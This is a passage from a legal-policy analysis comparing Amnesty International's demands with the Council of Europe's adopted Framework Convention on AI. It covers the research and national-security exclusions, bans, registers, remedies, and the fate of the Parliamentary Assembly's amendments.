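Article 3(3) excludes research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use". The exclusion stops applying when "testing or similar activities" could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Articles 13 and 25(2) apply even to excluded research. Article 13 calls on Parties to enable supervised environments for developing and testing AI, and under Article 25(2) they exchange information about risks, including those that arise in research.

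Amnesty International wanted the Convention to cover research clearly, from the first concept to testing. Otherwise, it argued, developers could create systems that violate rights by design, or put them to real use "under the guise of testing". It acknowledged the exception for risky tests but complained that the draft did not explain how to assess a test's potential to interfere with rights.

The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report states that research must still respect human rights law, domestic law and professional ethics. Once a system becomes available for use, it must "in principle" comply with the Convention, including in its design and development. This partly answers Amnesty's objection, because if a developer releases a system with a discriminatory design, the state cannot ignore the flaw on the grounds that it arose during research.

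Amnesty's evidence also fits the exception better than the exclusion. Amnesty cited a 2020 UN report on racism that described governments and companies testing dangerous new technology on migrants at borders. Testing technology on asylum seekers could clearly interfere with their rights, so Article 3(3) should keep the tests within the treaty.

The complaint about assessment is stronger. The Convention does not specify who should judge whether a test could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and the Explanatory Report gives no criteria. Article 16 requires states to have measures for identifying risks, but only for activities within the treaty's scope. A state may therefore have to assess a test's risks before it knows whether the Convention requires that assessment. The Conference of the Parties could recommend an interpretation, but only after the treaty comes into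 force.

The words "testing or similar activities" leave a further gap. The drafters list data collection, model building and testing as separate stages of an AI system's life. A company that copies millions of faces from the internet to train a recognition system affects the privacy of the people pictured long before any test, but it is unclear whether the copying counts as an activity similar to testing. If it does not, the Convention would cover it only after the system became available, and perhaps never if the company abandoned the project. Data protection law may cover such cases, but Amnesty was right that the treaty's position is uncertain.

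### Face recognition at a protest

Police in a Council of Europe member state that has joined the Convention might use live face recognition at a demonstration to look for people wanted for violent crimes. Once the Convention is in force, it would apply because this is ordinary policing. The state would need measures to assess the risks, including the risk that people stay away from protests. It would also have to ensure suitable transparency and oversight, protect personal data, and meet the duties on documentation and complaints, but these requirements do not prohibit the use of live face recognition.

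A month later the government announces that a foreign power is behind the protests. The intelligence service takes over the same cameras and software and stores the faces of everyone who attends.

Under the adopted text, the state no longer has to apply the Convention to this operation. A protester can still argue before the national courts, and eventually in Strasbourg, that the surveillance has no proper legal basis or is disproportionate. National law may also require a risk assessment or provide an oversight body, but the Convention requires neither here. If the police keep searching the footage for ordinary suspects, the Convention still covers that use. The announcement alone should not trigger the exclusion, because the operation must really relate to national security, but the treaty does not assign an outside body to check the claim.

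Under Amnesty's test the Convention would continue to apply, and the state would have to justify each departure from it. The state could probably keep the watch list secret during an investigation, if a law allowed this and publication would warn the suspects. Having no risk assessment would be much harder to justify, since a confidential one would reveal nothing to a foreign power. The state would decide first, but its Article 26 oversight body could examine the reasons. Storing every face would probably fail the three-part test under either text, but under Amnesty's version an independent body could discover the storage without waiting for a protester to find out and sue. Amnesty would still consider this second best, because it also wanted a ban on public facial recognition.

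### The EU's instruction to stay silent

The Conference of the Parties could at least discuss what counts as national security, since it may recommend how states should interpret the Convention. The EU, so far the only signatory to have ratified, does not plan to take part in that discussion. In recital 4 of its decision of 21 April 2026, the Council of the European Union wrote that in the Conference's meetings the Commission "should refrain from discussing or taking any position" on AI activities related to national security.

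The Council gave three reasons: the Convention excludes these activities, the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for national security, and the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. The first reason simplifies Article 3(2), which allows but does not require states to leave security out. The third is the treaty provision that governments invoked in Case C-623/17. The court's ruling in that case shows that national security and EU law can overlap, yet under the recital, the Commission is to avoid the subject altogether. The ruling does not make the recital unlawful, because it concerned the reach of existing EU law and not what the EU says in an international body.

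The instruction is in a recital, which explains the decision but is not one of its operative articles. It will still carry weight, because the Council also wants a say in every position the EU takes in the Conference. The Council intends the EU to join in place of its 27 member states, so they would have no separate seats from which to raise the matter. That would leave it to Parties outside the EU, such as Norway or the United Kingdom if they ratify.

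## Amnesty's other demands and the decisions of April and May 2024

Removing the Convention's exemptions would extend it to more uses of AI but would not make states' duties stricter. Much of Amnesty International's submission was about those duties. The table compares Amnesty's remaining demands with the text the Council of Europe adopted on 17 May 2024. Most of the wording relevant to the demands marked "partly met" was already in the March draft, so that label does not imply a concession by the ministers.

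| Amnesty's demand | Adopted provision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban named uses of AI | Article 16(4): each state assesses the need for bans | Not met |
| Cover regional and local government | Article 33: federal states may limit their duties | Partly met |
| Set out rights, not "principles" | Articles 6–13: still principles | Not met |
| Create public registers of AI systems | Article 14(2): documentation, but no register | Not met |
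| Require due diligence and published impact assessments | Article 16(1)–(3): risk management, but no publication | Partly met |
| Strengthen remedies | Articles 14 and 15: complaints, and enough information to contest decisions | Partly met |
| Guarantee participation by affected people | Articles 16(2), 19, 23 and 25: consultation, mostly "where appropriate" | Not met |
| Remove qualifiers such as "seek to ensure" | Four uses of "seek to ensure" remain | Not met |

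### Bans

Amnesty wanted the Convention to ban public facial recognition, social scoring, predictive policing, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, which sorts people by physical traits. It also wanted a ban on risk assessment and profiling tools that violate the rights of migrants and asylum seekers. The Convention bans none of these. Article 16(4) instead requires each Party to assess whether it needs a moratorium, ban or other measure for uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

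This duty arises only after a government itself decides that a use is incompatible with those values, so a government that sees nothing wrong with predictive policing has no duty to assess it. Article 4 helps a little because it requires measures to keep AI activities consistent with human rights obligations, and a government could hardly permit a use it had found to violate them. But the Convention has no common list of unacceptable uses and no criteria for drawing one up. The European Data Protection Supervisor had objected to the lack of such "red lines" before the last round of talks, as Ævarsdóttir noted in her report to the Parliamentary Assembly.

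Amnesty cited the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights in support, but the High Commissioner's office gave less support to a permanent ban on public facial recognition than to some of the other bans Amnesty wanted. In 2021 the office called for bans on AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law. For remote biometric recognition in public places, it asked only for a moratorium until authorities could show that the technology met privacy standards and had no significant accuracy problems or discriminatory effects. In 2023 it supported bans on emotion recognition, individual crime prediction and some biometric categorisation.

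### Regional and local government

Article 33 lets a federal state reserve the right to accept only the duties that fit its division of powers, provided that the Convention applies to its central government. If a provision is the responsibility of constituent states, and the federal constitution does not oblige them to legislate, the federal government must inform them of the provision "with its favourable opinion" and encourage them to act.

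Amnesty International called this a loophole, because public bodies often use AI locally. It pointed to the New York police, who used facial recognition to identify and locate Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter activist. If the United States ratified with this reservation, the Convention would apply to federal agencies such as the FBI, but probably not to a city police force. Amnesty contrasted this with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the UN Human Rights Committee says binds each state as a whole, including its regional and local authorities.

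The loophole exists, but it is narrower than Amnesty's demand suggests. In a unitary state such as France, the Convention covers every municipality. A federal state must formally claim the reservation when it signs or joins, so other governments will know about it, and the Conference of the Parties can discuss its effects. The Covenant also still binds federal states at every level of government.

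### Principles and rights

Chapter III of the treaty sets out "general common principles", such as transparency, equality and privacy, which each Party implements in a way suited to its legal system. Amnesty asked instead for obligations to protect rights, and for a longer list that included freedom of expression, asylum, fair trial and social protection. It also wanted the treaty to address harm abroad by banning exports of AI that violates human rights and by protecting against labour exploitation and environmental damage during AI development.

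Ævarsdóttir agreed that the chapter should have referred to rights. The negotiating states were already bound by treaties that recognise equality and privacy as individual rights, so the change would not have created new ones. The treaty's being a framework convention did not prevent the change either, because the Council of Europe's Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities refers to individual rights.

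But the label matters less than Amnesty implied. Most of the chapter's articles begin "Each Party shall", and Article 4 covers all the human rights that bind a state, including those missing from Chapter III. The loss is clearest in countries whose courts apply treaties directly, because people there could more easily have relied on a provision worded as a right.

### Registers and impact assessments

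Article 14(2) requires states to ensure that relevant information about AI systems that could "significantly affect human rights" is documented and given to authorised bodies and, "where appropriate and applicable", to affected people. Amnesty International objected that the draft did not specify what counts as a significant effect, what the documents must contain, or whether the developer, the user or a public authority must write them. The adopted article does not specify these either.

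Amnesty's alternative was a public database in which developers would register their systems, even during testing, and public and private users would register each use. Journalists and campaigners could then find out, for example, that a welfare office had bought a fraud-detection system before anyone complained about it. As Ævarsdóttir recalled, the Council of Europe's Assembly had recommended in 2020 that states keep a register of all AI applications used in policing and criminal justice. The Assembly did not ask for such a register in the Convention.

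Amnesty wanted risk management duties to apply to companies and other users of AI. Developers would have to look for human rights harm throughout their supply chains and their products' lives, as the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights recommend. Anyone deploying a system would have to publish an impact assessment beforehand, covering its legality, its likely effects on marginalised people and the environment, and whether AI was appropriate for the task. Article 16 instead requires states to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating risks, but it does not require anyone to publish the results.

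Article 16 is the only provision discussed here that changed in substance. Under the March draft, states' risk measures "should" do seven things, including monitoring and documenting risks and considering the views of people whose rights the system may affect. Amnesty had complained that these requirements were not binding. The Council of Europe deleted "should" from the final text, so the "shall" at the start of the sentence now governs the whole list and makes it mandatory, although two items still apply only "where appropriate". The Assembly had not proposed the deletion, and nothing in its opinion or the ministers' agenda explains it. It may have been a drafting correction, and no source connects it with Amnesty.

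### Remedies and participation

Amnesty was more positive about remedies and called it "commendable" that the draft provided for them. Article 14 requires accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations, a way to complain to a competent authority, and enough information for affected people to contest a decision. But the general duty to provide remedies applies only "to the extent remedies are required" by a state's international obligations, so a state with fewer obligations has to provide fewer remedies. Article 15 requires effective procedural safeguards for people whose rights an AI system significantly affects.

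Amnesty also asked for a right to an explanation of decisions made with AI. The Convention has no such separate right, but its duty to provide enough information to contest a decision serves much of the same purpose. The Council of Europe suggested in its draft explanatory report that transparency could mean giving people a list of the factors a system considers. It made explanations subject to technical feasibility and said states must balance disclosure against interests such as trade secrets.

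Amnesty also asked for public interest organisations to have the right to bring cases on their own initiative, but the Convention does not give them this right. The omission matters because people who do not know that an AI system assessed them are unlikely to complain.

On participation, Amnesty wanted states to fund community representatives and limit the lobbying power of industry and state actors. Under Article 19, states need only "seek to ensure" that they consider important questions about AI through public discussion and consultation, "as appropriate". The Conference of the Parties could still meet another of Amnesty's requests by writing participation into its rules of procedure, which it must adopt by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force.

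### How loose wording adds to the exemptions

Amnesty complained that most articles begin with a firm "shall" and then weaken it with phrases such as "as appropriate" and "seek to ensure". One phrase on its list, "where possible", does not occur in the draft's articles, although Article 26 has the similar "where practicable". The general complaint was accurate. If a state only has to "seek to ensure" a result and doesn't achieve it, the state can defend itself by saying that it tried, which would not be enough if it had to "ensure" the result.

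Ævarsdóttir saw no reason why Article 4 should require measures to "ensure" respect for human rights when Article 5 requires only measures that "seek to ensure" the protection of democratic institutions. But she partly answered another of Amnesty's complaints, that references to domestic law let states carry on as before. According to the draft explanatory report, these references matter only where domestic law protects people better than international law. If states apply this consistently, their international obligations remain the minimum.

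The loose wording affects companies even in a state that, like Norway, chooses to apply every chapter to them. If a supermarket chain there scans customers' faces to guess their mood, the state must have measures for the chain to identify and document the risks, but the chain need not publish anything. Shoppers' views count only "where appropriate". Whether shoppers learn about the system may depend on whether it could significantly affect human rights and whether telling them is "appropriate and applicable". The state need not consider a ban unless it thinks the practice is incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Data protection law may well be stricter, but it already applies without the Convention. Amnesty's version would make emotion recognition illegal.

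The loose wording also weakens the case for exemptions, because a government that may adapt its measures to the level of risk and to its own legal system has less need for an exemption.

### The Assembly's amendments

The Parliamentary Assembly approved the draft on 18 April by 66 votes to none, with no abstentions, according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*. Most of the Assembly's roughly 300 members did not vote. In its opinion, the Assembly called the unequal treatment of public and private actors "a significant loophole", but it did not propose an amendment on companies. Ævarsdóttir had considered it unrealistic to reopen the compromise on companies.

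The Assembly proposed 11 amendments on other points. The amendment closest to Amnesty's demands would have deleted the defence exclusion and let states restrict the Convention's application only for AI activities "necessary to protect" national security or defence. This test was easier to meet than Amnesty's because it required the security activity to be necessary, rather than each departure from the Convention. The amendment also contained none of Amnesty's rules on autonomous weapons.

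The Assembly wanted states to set up mechanisms for prohibiting or limiting uses "considered incompatible" with human rights, rather than only assess the need for such measures. Ævarsdóttir intended this to include uses that the Conference of the Parties considered incompatible, which would have ended each government's control over that decision. But the amendment did not name any uses, so it only partly met Amnesty's demand.

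Three more amendments overlapped with the submission in part. One would have added a reference to judicial authorities or judicial review to the provision on complaints or to the explanatory report. Two would have added environmental protection to the treaty, one of them also covering health. The remaining five had no specific counterpart in Amnesty's list:

- a mention of free and fair elections;
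- human review of AI decisions;
- protection for whistleblowers;
- investigative and other powers for national oversight bodies;
- a role for parliaments in following up the treaty.

The Assembly proposed nothing on registers, published impact assessments, the federal clause or research. It also proposed no changes to the qualifiers, although Ævarsdóttir had criticised them.

The overlap does not show that Amnesty influenced the Assembly. Ævarsdóttir received the submission on 11 April and summarised it in her report, dated five days later. She wrote that she had based her amendments on some of the proposals from interested groups or on her own earlier proposals to the negotiators. The security amendment drew on an option in the December 2023 draft, and the wording on bans resembled earlier drafts. The Conference of INGOs had also asked her for a necessity test on national security.

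### The ministers' decision

The Committee of Ministers included none of the 11 amendments in the Convention's text. The decisive step probably came on 30 April, when the Ministers' Deputies, the ambassadors who do most of the committee's work, approved the draft and invited the ministers to adopt it. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* records that meeting. According to the agenda for the ministers' session, in the Council of Europe's *133rd Session of the Committee of Ministers* (2024), the Deputies "took note with appreciation" of the Assembly's opinion. The agenda gives no reason for leaving the amendments out.

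The ministers adopted the Convention without debating the decision. The Council of Europe's *Minutes of the sitting held at the Palais de l'Europe* (2024) record that the chair asked for comments on the agenda, saw none, and declared it adopted together with the decisions on the treaty, Ukraine and other matters. Amnesty had asked the ministers for a revised text, but by then they only had to confirm the text their ambassadors had approved.

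### The case for general wording, and ECNL's reply

The main defence of the outcome is that a stricter treaty would have attracted fewer states. In the draft explanatory report, the Council of Europe justified flexibility by pointing to the variety of the negotiating states' legal systems and of the settings in which people use AI. The Assembly accepted this reasoning. It valued the treaty partly for its global reach and expected further instruments to fill in the details.

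In a letter to Secretary of State Antony Blinken, quoted by Ævarsdóttir, civil society groups argued that the United States could take an exception to provisions that conflicted with its law, rather than asking every other country to give up safeguards. The negotiators instead forbade almost all reservations and wrote duties loose enough for every state to accept. This avoids a varying set of formal exceptions, but also lowers the common standard for states that would have accepted more.

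Defenders also expect the Conference of the Parties to make the treaty more precise over time. The Conference's recommendations do not bind states, but according to the draft explanatory report, states should take them into account in good faith. Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director who had pushed for a stronger text, said similar committees had helped turn the organisation's conventions on data protection and cybercrime into global benchmarks.

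Formal amendments will be harder because, under Article 28 of the Council of Europe treaty, an amendment takes effect only after every Party has accepted it. As the general wording attracts more states, tightening it will become more difficult. A supplementary agreement among willing states is more realistic.

ECNL, which had represented the Conference of INGOs in the process, was not persuaded. In *Council of Europe AI Convention adopted* (6 June 2024), it wrote that the ministers could have significantly improved the treaty by using the Assembly's amendments, which the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights had echoed. It said that calls to drop the blanket exemptions, treat companies and public bodies alike and avoid vague commitments "were blatantly ignored" instead. This fairly describes what happened to the amendments but omits the firmer wording of Article 16.

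ECNL promised to follow the treaty's signature and ratification and to press for the strongest possible implementation. It did not call on states to reject the treaty. In a guest article that July for the digital rights network EDRi, *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* (2024), ECNL said the next piece of work was a Council of Europe methodology for assessing AI's impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Amnesty had wanted the Convention itself to include a detailed framework for such assessments.
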